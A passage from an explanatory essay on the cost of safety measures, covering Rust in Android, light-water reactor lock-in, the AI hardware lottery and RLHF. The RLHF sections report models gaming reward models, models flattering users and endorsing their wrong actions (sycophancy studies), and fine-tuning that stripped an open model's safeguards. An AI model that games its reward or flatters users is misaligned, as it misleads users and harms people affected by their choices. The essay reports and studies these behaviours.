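Garbage collection uses processor time and extra memory, and it can pause a program at awkward moments. A payroll system can tolerate a short pause, but an operating system or a browser's display engine often can't, so their developers stayed with C and C++. Android contains a lot of Java, but *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) describes Java and the related language Kotlin as complements to the low-level languages, not substitutes for them.

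### How Rust avoids most of the cost

Rust began in 2006 as a personal project of Graydon Hoare, a programmer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla later sponsored it, and the first stable version came out in 2015. Its designers drew on academic work, including Cyclone, a safer dialect of C that researchers at AT&T and Cornell University had built in the early 2000s.

Rust does most of its checking in the compiler, the tool that turns source code into machine instructions before the program runs. Each piece of data has one owner, usually a variable. When the program leaves the section of code where the owner exists, it releases the memory automatically. Other parts of the program may borrow the data, but the compiler won't build the program if a borrower could still be using the data after its owner is gone. These checks run on the developer's machine, so they don't slow the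 finished product, but Rust programs still check some positions as they run, which slows them slightly.

Wallach rates Rust's speed and memory use as competitive with C. Sometimes the safer language is much faster because it makes other protections unnecessary, so the safety tax is negative. Browser makers often run risky C++ code in a sandbox, a sealed-off process that limits the damage from an error but slows the code. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) reports that Chrome's Rust code for generating QR codes ran 20 times faster once engineers removed a sandbox it no longer needed.

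The guarantee has gaps because the compiler cannot verify some operations, such as controlling hardware. Programmers put these operations in blocks marked "unsafe" and check them by hand. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in such blocks. Rust's standard libraries also contain them, and Bae (2026), in *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust*, reported errors in those libraries that code outside any unsafe block could trigger.

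### The Android figures

The Android team began steering new work towards memory-safe languages around 2019 because memory errors were becoming more expensive and complicated to manage. Google's published counts of these errors have fallen since, apart from a slight rise in 2023.

| Year | Android vulnerabilities due to memory errors | Share of all Android vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
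| 2022 | 85 | 36% |
| 2024 | 36 (projected from 27 by September) | 24% |

In 2025, memory errors' share of vulnerabilities fell below 20%. The total number of vulnerabilities had stayed fairly steady up to 2022, at around 20 a month, so other kinds became more common as memory errors declined. But those other kinds were usually less serious. According to Google (2022), memory errors made up 36% of that year's vulnerabilities and 86% of the ones it rated critical.

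Google acknowledged that this correlation does not prove that the languages caused the fall. Over the same years it had introduced new tools for finding and containing errors in C and C++, although it said other projects had used such tools without a similar drop. Rust is also unlikely to explain the whole fall, because Android has supported it only since 2021, and in the 2022 release it accounted for about 21% of new code in the low-level languages. Some of the early improvement probably came from writing more of the system in Java and Kotlin.

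Vander Stoep compared the languages more directly, by counting memory vulnerabilities per line of code. By November 2025, the team had found one potential vulnerability in Android's roughly five million lines of Rust, and had fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. An estimate based on a single vulnerability is very uncertain, but even if the Rust code contained ten more undiscovered ones, its density would be 2.2 per million lines, still about 450 times lower than that of the C and C++ code.

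The two bodies of code differ in other ways. People have had many more years to find errors in the C and C++ code. When Google gave the 1,000 figure earlier, it was referring to components such as media and Bluetooth, which handle complicated data from outside and may have more errors than average. Engineers writing a component today also know more about past mistakes. These differences could shrink the gap considerably, though they seem unlikely to explain most of it.

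Google had expected Rust to improve security, but was more surprised by its effect on development speed. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25% less time in review. Developers also rolled back (withdrew because of a fault) medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones.

These productivity figures are weaker evidence than the error counts. Vander Stoep compared only changes by Android's platform developers, many of whom write both languages, but nobody assigned the languages at random. A C++ change often alters old code that many other parts depend on, which makes it slower to review and easier to get wrong. The developers who took up Rust first may also have been unusually able or enthusiastic. Rust's advantage in review time grew between 2023 and 2024, which Vander Stoep tentatively attributed to the team's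 growing experience. A company new to Rust would therefore probably see a smaller one. A proper test would have equally skilled teams build the same component in both languages.

### Leaving the old code alone

Most low-level software is still written in C or C++, because companies own enormous amounts of it and a rewrite adds nothing that customers can see. Wallach cites one industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines, or $1,000 a line. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated in *The Great Refactor* (2025) that securing 100 million lines of important open-source code would save about $2bn. At $1,000 a line, rewriting them would cost $100bn.

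Training was another obstacle. Rust's compiler rejects many programs that an experienced C programmer would consider normal, and IFP describes Rust experts as scarce and expensive. Old programs are also hard to replace piece by piece when their parts depend closely on one another, and CPO Magazine notes that programs can slow down when safe and unsafe components communicate. Existing C code and C programmers gave each new project a reason to use C as well, which is a form of lock-in.

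Google avoided most of the cost of rewriting by keeping its old code and writing new code in memory-safe languages. This works because people find and fix errors as code ages, so most errors are in recent code. If an error survives for 2.5 years on average, the fraction remaining after *t* years is e^(−*t*/2.5), or about 14% after five years. New code therefore has about 7.4 times as many errors per line as five-year-old code. A study of open-source projects found longer lifetimes, which imply a ratio of 3.4. At either ratio, a firm prevents more errors by writing its next million lines in Rust than by translating a million old lines.

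Google simulated a system that doubles in size every six years and takes ten years to move new work to memory-safe languages. In the simulation, memory errors fell sharply even though the amount of C and C++ kept growing. The estimates of how long errors last leave out errors that nobody has found. The model also depends on old and new code working together, and Google has funded tools that connect Rust to C++. In the first three quarters of 2025, its Android developers added slightly more Rust than C++.

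### Official warnings

US agencies started recommending memory-safe languages in late 2022. The National Security Agency published its advice shortly before Google's first figures came out (Malwarebytes, *Android is slowly mastering memory management vulnerabilities*, 2022). In October 2024, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI went further in their guidance, calling it "dangerous" to start new product lines for critical infrastructure in C or C++ where a safe alternative was readily available. They also wanted makers of existing products to publish a plan for memory safety by 1 January 2026. But CISA (2025) described the guidance as voluntary, so there was no penalty for missing the deadline.

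The advice came too late to explain Android's change of course, which had begun three years earlier. Engineers already knew about the problem. Google reports that memory errors had consistently caused more than 65% of vulnerabilities across the industry for over a decade, despite heavy spending on C and C++ tools. Warnings did not reduce the commercial disadvantage of acting on them. Before Rust, a browser maker that insisted on memory safety would have had to ship a slower browser and risk losing users to its rivals. Research removed most of that disadvantage, and large companies then adopted Rust for new code before the government asked them to. Official advice may since have helped engineers persuade their managers, but the Android figures cannot be used to measure that.

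Mozilla paid for much of Rust's early development and released the language for free, so Google and others benefited from work they had not funded. Google has since granted $1m to the Rust Foundation, which supports the language, but that is a small sum for a company of its size. A firm that needed to recover its costs by selling Rust might never have started developing it.

### Translating old code with AI

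AI has started to make rewriting much cheaper. In May 2026 Sumner used a team of AI agents to move Bun's 535,496 lines from Zig to Rust in 11 days. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, or 31 cents a line. He estimated that three engineers would have needed a year to do it by hand. Even at $500,000 per engineer, the work would have cost less than $3 a line, so the trillion-dollar estimate may be far too high for some software. The main obstacle, more than salaries, was that the team would have had to stop fixing bugs and adding features for a year, which Sumner said they would never have done.

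The translation broke 19 things that had worked before, all of which the team has since fixed. The new version ran 2–5% faster in Sumner's tests. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the AI model, so he had an interest in reporting a success. According to heise online's *AI Porting*, critics objected that the agents had overused unsafe blocks, where the compiler's protection is weaker. Those blocks held about 4% of the code by July, about the same share as in Android.

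Bun was also unusually easy to verify, because its tests make over a million checks and do not depend on the language the program is written in. Many older programs have no such tests. Bai and Palit (2025) warn in *RustAssure* that AI translations often contain subtle bugs that ordinary tests miss. Wallach, whose DARPA programme has funded six teams since June 2025 to automate translation from C to Rust, thinks that showing two programs behave alike is harder than translating one into the other.

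Companies are therefore moving cautiously. Google used AI to replace a C library for GIF images without losing speed, but InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the translations still needed human oversight. A senior Microsoft engineer announced a goal of removing all of the company's C and C++ by 2030. According to The Stack, the engineer later clarified that Microsoft was not about to rewrite Windows.

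A handful of volunteers maintain many of the open-source libraries that thousands of businesses use. Even with cheaper translation, no single business gains enough to fund the work for all the others, so IFP doubts that the market will secure these libraries. It has proposed a $100m programme, paid for mostly by the US government, to translate 100 million lines of code before 2030. That comes to $1 a line, and IFP expects the saving to be 20 times as large.

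## Nuclear reactor design and the effect of an early lead

Existing C code gave programmers a reason to keep using C, and economists have described a similar effect in nuclear power. Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water carries heat away from the fuel and slows the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. The US Department of Energy's *Quadrennial Technology Review 2015* (2016) reported over 350 of these reactors in operation worldwide. In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan wrote that light water was considered inferior to other technologies and attributed its dominance largely to early adoption and heavy development, which began with the US Navy.

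### From submarines to power stations

In the 1940s American engineers were considering many kinds of reactor. One, the Daniels Pile, was a gas-cooled power reactor with its fuel in a bed of pebbles. After the project was cancelled, a team of its engineers moved to work on a submarine reactor cooled by pressurised water (Touran 2020, *Nuclear Reactor Development History*).

Water-cooled reactors suited the Navy because they could be small enough for a submarine. Neutrons travel only a fifth as far in water as in graphite, the material that slowed them in the first reactors. Naval engineers were also used to water systems. Hyman Rickover, who ran the programme, at first preferred liquid sodium, which allowed silent pumps and high efficiency. But the sodium and the steel were incompatible, and both the prototype and the submarine *Seawolf* developed leaks. The Navy later gave *Seawolf* a water-cooled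 reactor like the one that had powered the *Nautilus* since January 1955.

The first US commercial nuclear plant, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, developed from a cancelled reactor project for an aircraft carrier. It ran successfully, but Touran puts its capital cost at about ten times that of an equivalent fossil-fuel plant. Ten New England utilities then paid for a water-cooled plant at Rowe, Massachusetts, which reached full power in January 1961 and cost 23% less to build than projected. By then, the Navy's programme had developed suitable pumps, valves and welding methods at public expense.

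From 1963, General Electric and Westinghouse offered complete plants at a fixed price. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Industry Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) credits these offers with reducing buyers' uncertainty and winning both companies their first full-scale commercial orders. The plants cost far more to build than the agreed prices, and the manufacturers lost hundreds of millions of dollars on about a dozen of them. But utilities then ordered many more light-water plants on terms that made the buyer pay for overruns.

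France had its own reactor design, which used graphite to slow the neutrons and carbon dioxide gas for cooling. It ran on natural uranium, so France did not need enriched fuel from the United States. France had strong political reasons to avoid light-water reactors, but the state electricity company came to prefer them because it expected them to be cheaper and American firms were already selling them in quantity. The government gave up the gas-graphite design in 1969 and later built dozens of reactors based on a design licensed from Westinghouse.

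### How a small lead grows

A technology has increasing returns if each sale makes it more attractive to the next buyer. The company that builds the first plant of a reactor design learns from its mistakes. Suppliers set up factories for the parts, operators gain experience, and regulators learn how to assess the design. This makes the next plant cheaper and less risky, so the next buyer is more likely to choose the same design. A rival design without orders doesn't improve in this way, and nobody finds out how good it could have become.

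Economists often describe the fall in cost with a learning rate, the percentage by which cost drops each time the total number built doubles. If the first plant costs *C*, the *n*th costs *C* × *n*^(−*b*), where 2^(−*b*) equals one minus the learning rate. Suppose the first water-cooled plant and the first gas-cooled plant each cost $5bn, but the learning rate is 10% for water and 15% for gas.

| Number built of that design | Cost of the latest water plant | Cost of the latest gas plant |
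|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.00bn | $5.00bn |
| 2 | $4.50bn | $4.25bn |
| 4 | $4.05bn | $3.61bn |
| 8 | $3.65bn | $3.07bn |
| 16 | $3.28bn | $2.61bn |

When both designs have equal experience behind them, gas is cheaper from the second plant onwards. But if the first order happens to go to water, the next buyer chooses between a second water plant at $4.5bn and a first gas plant at $5bn. If buyers look only at price, this one and every later one will choose water.

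The more water plants are built, the more it costs to switch to gas. After eight water plants, the next five would cost $17.4bn in total, while the first five gas plants would cost $20.2bn. Someone would have to pay the extra $2.8bn before gas became cheaper at the sixth plant. No single utility has a reason to do so, because most of the savings would go to later buyers. A manufacturer might, if it expected to recover the money from future sales. General Electric and Westinghouse took a similar risk with their fixed-price plants, but on the design that was already ahead.

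US nuclear plants became more expensive to build during the 1970s as they grew larger and safety rules tightened, so falling construction costs can't explain the continued success of light-water reactors. Their operating record, trained staff and established suppliers probably mattered more.

### What happens when cooling fails

A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the waste products in its fuel are radioactive. This heat is initially about 6% of full power, or 180 megawatts in a reactor that normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat. If a light-water reactor loses its water, the chain reaction stops for lack of slow neutrons, but the fuel can still get hot enough to melt. NEI Magazine notes that the safety systems of pressurised water reactors need a power source to run their cooling pumps. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power,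 and three reactor cores melted.

A modern pebble-bed reactor uses helium for cooling and graphite to slow the neutrons. Each pebble is 6 cm across and contains 10,000 to 20,000 particles of uranium fuel, coated in carbon and silicon carbide to hold in the radioactive products. The chain reaction weakens sharply as the core heats up. The core also produces only about 3 kilowatts of heat per litre, compared with roughly 100 in a pressurised water reactor, so the heat that remains after the chain reaction stops can escape without pumps. Water-cooled reactors were attractive for submarines because they are compact, but their compactness makes this heat harder to remove if the pumps fail.

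At the HTR-PM, a pebble-bed plant in Shandong province that has operated commercially since December 2023, Chinese researchers tested whether a reactor core would cool by itself after losing power. *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant*, from the German reactor safety organisation GRS, describes two identical tests on a reactor running at 200 megawatts of heat, 80% of its maximum. The researchers switched off the power to the blowers and pumps. The shutdown rods went in, and the core cooled without further action. Power Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone* reports that no commercial-scale reactor of this type had cooled this way before.

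In March 2024 JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, stopped the gas circulators of a 30-megawatt test reactor while it was running at full power, without triggering a shutdown. The reactor's power fell to about zero by itself. But the reactor is only about an eighth the size of one of the Chinese units, and JAEA left the separate cooling system around its vessel running. JAEA had switched off both the circulators and that cooling system in an earlier test, but at 30% power.

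GRS objects to calling the Chinese plant "inherently safe", because the tests covered only one kind of accident. Air leaking into the core could corrode the graphite, although serious damage would probably require two leaks at once. The water in the steam generator is at higher pressure than the helium, so it could also leak in, which would speed up the chain reaction. The plant has no pressure-tight containment building and relies heavily on the particle coatings to hold in radioactive material.

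### Whether a better design lost

*The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* argues that light water's early lead held back safety because dependence on the established design kept engineers from developing a safer reactor, even after severe accidents. The pebble-bed results make this plausible, but they come from a modern design. The gas-graphite reactors that France abandoned had metal fuel without the protective coatings of pebble-bed fuel, and some of the fuel in one of them melted in October 1969.

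Earlier helium-cooled plants also had serious problems. Germany's THTR-300 closed in 1989, after the equivalent of only 423 days at full power, for what GRS calls technical, safety and economic reasons. Fort St. Vrain in Colorado closed the same year after a decade of unreliable operation, partly because water kept leaking into it. Passive cooling works best in small reactors, which lack the economies of scale of large ones. There is still no generally accepted way to treat radioactive graphite waste.

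Britain provides a partial test of whether experience would have solved such problems. It opened the first full-scale commercial nuclear plant, the gas-cooled Calder Hall, in 1956, and then built about 40 gas-cooled reactors. When it ordered another plant in the 1980s, it chose a pressurised water reactor. The British gas-cooled reactors used neither pebble fuel nor helium coolant, so this doesn't settle how good the pebble bed could have been. But it shows that a long national lead was not enough to keep Britain ordering a design that remained expensive. Cowan's evidence explains well why light-water reactors became dominant, but it gives much weaker grounds for thinking that they displaced a better design.

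Light-water reactors have also become safer. According to the *Abridged history of reactor and fuel cycle technologies development*, US utilities responding to a survey strongly favoured keeping the technology but urged developers to add passive safety features. The programme that followed led to new designs, including Westinghouse's AP1000, which stores water above the reactor so that gravity and evaporation can remove heat for three days without electricity or operator action. The utilities got some of the safety benefits of a new design without abandoning the technology they knew, though the two AP1000s in Georgia still opened about seven years late and cost more than $30bn.

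### Advanced reactors in 2026

On 9 November 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved construction of four pebble-bed reactors at a chemical plant in Texas. The permit was the first in the US for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly 60 years, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026), and the third for an advanced reactor that year, according to the commission's *NRC Issues First Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years* (2026).

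The plant's owner, Dow, has not yet decided to build. It expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027, and the reactors would start up in the early 2030s at the earliest. They would need a separate operating licence. Each reactor, an Xe-100, would produce 80 megawatts of electricity, so it would take about 14 to match one large light-water reactor.

The Xe-100 reactor appeals to Dow partly because of its safety. Its developer, X-energy, expects it to need an emergency planning zone of only 400 metres, compared with 16 kilometres for a conventional plant. The reactor could therefore stand beside a factory and supply it with steam as well as electricity. But the government has paid much of the cost of catching up with light-water reactors. The Department of Energy's *Dow, X-energy Receive Construction Permit for Advanced Nuclear Project in Texas* (2026) describes decades of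 public support for gas-cooled reactors and their fuel, and current support for the Texas project. X-energy also has to build its own fuel factory, whereas a new light-water plant can buy from existing suppliers.

Smaller projects are moving faster. The Department of Energy selected 11 for a pilot programme in August 2025, and Oklo's Groves test reactor has since achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction (World Nuclear News, *US test reactors achieve milestones*, 2026). Four microreactors had reached that stage by 4 July 2026 (World Nuclear News, *Criticality for fourth US microreactor to meet 4 July deadline*, 2026). These tests reveal little about the price of electricity. Costs are still high and some projects are troubled (Young, *Is nuclear finally moving faster?*, 2026). No small modular reactor operates commercially in the United States yet (Udinmwen, *US regulators authorize four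 modular reactors at an industrial site*, 2026).

### The hardware lottery in AI

AI designs also compete on unequal terms, because some suit the available chips better than others. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) used the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it fits existing hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary methods decades before 2010, but most of the computation is multiplying large grids of numbers, and ordinary processors were badly suited to it. Graphics processors could do many of these multiplications at once. Companies had developed them largely for video games, so gamers had paid for the hardware, much as the Navy had paid for the early work on water-cooled reactors. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train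 a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics processors.

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, fit graphics processors especially well. Earlier language networks processed a passage one word at a time, but a transformer in training can process all the words together. Chip makers have since added features specifically for transformers. Designs that need other operations are at a disadvantage. Hooker cites capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to recognize rotated objects better, which run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on graphics processors. Nobody knows whether they would have beaten the standard designs on chips that suited them.

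Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, cite Cowan's reactor study and look for early signs of the same process in AI. They sorted AI papers by topic and measured how evenly research was spread across topics and how different the topics were. On two of their three measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. In equal-sized samples, research involving companies was less diverse than other research on every measure. The difference was less clear between individual organisations, as MIT and Stanford were among the narrowest, along with Google and Microsoft.

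The study is only weak evidence of lock-in. Its data end in August 2020, before the rush into large language models, which has probably concentrated research further. It also measures the diversity of topics, not architectures, so papers on different topics would count as diverse even if they all used transformers.

### What it would cost to switch

AI companies can change designs more easily than electricity companies can. Dow's reactors would run for 60 years, but AI developers replace their leading models every year or so and often train the new one from scratch, so they can regularly try another architecture. Looped and diffusion language models are signs that the architecture can still change.

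The cost of switching to a new design depends mainly on whether it runs well on existing chips. If it does, the developer has to test it at increasing scale, rewrite some software and accept the risk of falling behind. Rewriting software is getting cheaper, as the AI translation of Bun showed. But if the design runs half as efficiently as a transformer, the safety tax is 100% by Leike's measure, and a company that spends $10bn a year on computing would have to spend another $10bn.

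A chip built for the new design could remove that penalty. Hooker estimated that developing a next-generation chip costs $30m to $80m and takes two to three years. Developing the most advanced chips probably costs several times more now, but even $500m is small compared with $10bn a year. The delay and the cost of replacing chips already in use are bigger obstacles. Hooker also notes that a chip pays off only if it is used for more than three years, so manufacturers prefer designs that already have customers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that this could lead the industry to neglect text diffusion in favour of transformers, even if diffusion would be better in the long run.

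*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) is more optimistic. It argues that researchers can influence hardware by writing algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, which creates a market for them. The largest AI companies have even more influence because some, including Google, design their own chips. They could pay for both a new architecture and its hardware if they expected to earn the money back.

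The transformer's lead therefore looks less secure than the light-water reactor's did by 1970, at least against rival architectures that can use the same chips. That makes it easier for a company to adopt a safer architecture, but also to abandon it for a faster one.

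## Training language models on human feedback

An AI company can change how it trains a model without buying new chips, so a safer training method is easier to adopt than a safer network design. The most widely adopted safer training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. Researchers worried about AI safety did much of the early work on RLHF, and most commercial chatbots now use it or methods derived from it.

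In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, a language model learns only to predict the next piece of text, mostly from the internet. This can leave it a poor assistant, a weakness that RLHF addresses. When researchers asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, what a list in a piece of code was for, it replied with four multiple-choice options and no answer, as an exam paper might.

### The three steps

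*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the version of RLHF that OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into a family of models called InstructGPT.

OpenAI first hired about 40 contractors to write example answers to roughly 13,000 prompts, some from customers and some written by the contractors themselves. It then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning.

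The second step was to train a reward model, a separate network that gives each answer a score. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so each ranking supplied many comparisons. The gap between two scores, r_A and r_B, predicts how often people would prefer answer A to answer B:

**P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))**

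If A and B have equal scores, the formula gives a 50% chance that the contractor chooses A. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the chance is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or 73%. If the contractor then chose B, the training procedure would lower A's score and raise B's. If the contractor chose A, the procedure would widen the gap between the scores, but with a push only about a third as strong.

The third step was reinforcement learning. The language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the training algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody had to read the answers at this stage, so a limited number of human judgements could guide a lot of training.

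The reward model only approximates what people like, and a language model that trains hard enough against it will find answers that score well for bad reasons. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model that came out of the first step. In simplified form, each answer earned

**r − w × ln(new probability ÷ old probability)**

where *w* sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose *w* is 0.2, and training has made an answer with a score of 1.5 ten times as likely as before. It earns 1.5 − 0.2 × 2.3, or 1.04. Training stops making an answer more likely once the penalty has used up its advantage over the alternatives.

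### What the InstructGPT study found

OpenAI built InstructGPT in three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The contractors compared answers to prompts from customers whose data OpenAI had kept out of training. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. That figure fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included some examples of following instructions, so part of the gap came from the way people had to prompt GPT-3.

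Training the largest InstructGPT model with reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing (one is a quadrillion calculations a second for a day), or 1.6% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. The computation needed to run a model is roughly proportional to its size, so a customer who liked the small InstructGPT as much as the full GPT-3 could get each answer with less than 1% of the computation. By the measure Leike later proposed, that is a performance tax of about −99% on the tasks customers were paying for.

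The first version of InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an alignment tax. They then mixed some of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning stage, so that the model kept training on ordinary text prediction. This reduced the losses on every test, and InstructGPT overtook GPT-3 on one, though it still lagged in translation and on two reading tests. The contractors liked its answers about as much as before. Strengthening the penalty for drift worked less well, because it lowered the reward a lot and never fully restored the test scores.

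The gains in safety were uneven. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but was no better without that instruction. It also showed no improvement on tests of social bias. When asked for toxic text, it wrote text much more toxic than GPT-3's. OpenAI had put helpfulness first during training and had not yet taught the model to refuse.

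The study measured the preferences of 40 contractors, who agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. A second group, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the first. The result therefore probably did not depend on the first group's tastes, but neither group was typical of the public.

### From safety research to standard practice

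Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher whose talk popularised the idea of an alignment tax, first wrote about training AI on human feedback in 2015 and began working on it full-time at OpenAI in 2017. Most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before then thought it impractical because human judgements are expensive. He wanted to get the simple version working so that he could move on to harder problems, such as supervising systems whose work people can't easily judge. The early experiments used simulated robots and Atari games, and later ones trained language models to write summaries.

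OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that InstructGPT models had become the default on its API, the service through which developers pay to use its models. This was the first time the company had applied its alignment research to a product.

Using customers' prompts helped make the method commercially valuable. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on two large collections of academic language tasks, and the contractors preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models almost 80% of the time. The academic collections consisted largely of tasks that are easy to mark, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of customers' use. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%, and for these tasks, asking people which answer they prefer is much easier than writing a marking scheme.

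OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022, and its competitors adopted similar methods. The human comparisons were slow and expensive to collect, so developers looked for ways to replace them. In December 2022 Anthropic published a method called constitutional AI, in which a language model does much of the judging. The developers write a list of principles, the "constitution". The model drafts an answer, criticises it against one of the principles and rewrites it. The developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better, and the reward model learns from these choices. Anthropic's first version used AI judgements for harmlessness and kept human ones for helpfulness.

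AI judgements can cost far less than human ones. Suppose a contractor earns $20 an hour and spends three minutes on each comparison. A hundred thousand comparisons would then cost $100,000. If a language model reads 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per comparison, at $1 per million tokens, the same number would cost $200. These figures are invented and real prices vary, but even large errors would leave AI judgements much cheaper. A company can also change a principle and redo all the comparisons within hours.

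### Whether it sped up the race

In 2023 Christiano defended his work on RLHF against people in the safety community who thought it had done more harm than good. He argued that researchers could not make much progress on harder alignment problems until they had implemented basic solutions and seen how those solutions failed. Many of the more ambitious methods also rely on learning a reward from costly human judgements. He thought the commercial effect had been modest, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and other people would have developed RLHF once it mattered to their business. In his view, ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent.

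Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, describes RLHF as crucial to ChatGPT's launch. Earlier chatbots had often been offensive, and RLHF made ChatGPT far more polite, which users, governments and the media welcomed. ChatGPT's success then helped start a furious, heavily funded race to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost everything.

One of Christiano's critics estimated that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10bn of extra investment in AI, mostly because of RLHF. Christiano at first found this unreasonable, but said he could probably accept it after learning that the critic put total AI investment at $200bn to $500bn a year, which made the increase 2–5%. Christiano's rough guess was that such an increase would bring human-level AI forward by one or two weeks, while the critic's was 8 to 16 weeks.

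The InstructGPT results count against Christiano's claim that imitation worked nearly as well. The contractors preferred the full InstructGPT 73% of the time over a model of the same size that had only imitated example answers. That rate does not measure how much better the answers were, since people can consistently prefer something only slightly better. The imitation model had also learned from only 13,000 prompts, and more examples might have narrowed the gap.

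Nobody can say with confidence how much the chat format, the free access and the full version of RLHF each contributed to the rush of users and investment that followed ChatGPT, because all three reached the public almost together. InstructGPT models had been the default on OpenAI's API for ten months before ChatGPT appeared without causing a comparable rush, which seems at first to support his view. But OpenAI noted that those models used a slightly different training method from the one in the study, and its first API model to go through the full reinforcement learning step came out only days before ChatGPT.

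It is also hard to know how soon others would have developed the method. Anthropic and DeepMind were working on it by 2022, but both employed people who had worked on it at OpenAI, so their work is weak evidence that the method would have appeared without the early safety research. Still, the commercial reward was so large that a long delay seems unlikely.

Nielsen's broader objection does not depend on the exact number of weeks. He calls most technical alignment work "market-supplied safety", because companies will pay for it as long as it makes their products acceptable. They have much less reason to pay for preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. Bad actors can also reuse alignment techniques or undo their effects. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful to someone trying to produce a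 pandemic virus. InstructGPT showed an early and much milder sign of the same problem when it wrote toxic text on request, since making a model better at following instructions also makes it better at following harmful ones.

The evidence on RLHF supports Nielsen's claim that alignment work makes AI easier to sell. He also concludes that much of this work has increased the risk of catastrophe, though he says he hopes he is wrong. Whether he is right depends on how dangerous future systems will be and how well governments manage them, and the history of one training method can't settle either question.

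### RLHF as a negative safety tax

Nielsen sees a danger in this, but *The case for a negative alignment tax* presents it as a proof of concept. According to the essay, the leading companies adopted RLHF because they needed it to compete, probably not out of concern about catastrophic risk, and their models became less toxic as a result. It quotes a 2022 Anthropic study in which this kind of training improved the abilities of large models but reduced those of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters. The essay argues that if researchers could find a technique that did the same for more serious dangers, companies would adopt it without persuasion.

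One reader replied that the people who rate answers usually judge helpfulness and harmlessness together. If they rewarded only helpfulness, the model would probably be more useful to customers, so training it to be harmless still makes it less useful than it could be. InstructGPT fits this objection. Its clearest improvements were in following instructions and not making things up, which customers want for themselves. Refusing dangerous requests mainly protects other people, and OpenAI left that for later. When companies did add refusals, users often complained.

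Another reader pointed out that a technique can make AI more useful on average and still leave a dangerous system easier to build than a safe one. The essay's writers agreed, but said a technique powerful enough to make safe systems more attractive would still be valuable. RLHF shows that a safety tax can be negative, but only for the kinds of safety users notice and want.

### Users' taste for flattery

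A model that learns to please people may learn to tell them what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. The InstructGPT study contained hints of this. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered several theories, including that a sock might help the brain come out of its meditative state, though it added that there was no hard evidence for them.

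*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. Some of the tests used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong, the models disagreed in 51% of cases on average.

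The same study included two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either flattering or not. Those who talked to the flattering version were 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Participants stated their intentions after a single conversation, so the experiment can't show whether they would keep using it for months.

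If users would choose a model that flatters them, companies have a direct commercial reason to build one. Some of the harm also falls on people who aren't customers. For example, a friend or partner who never gets an apology because a chatbot told the user they were right may never have used the chatbot, and so can't influence its design as a customer.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

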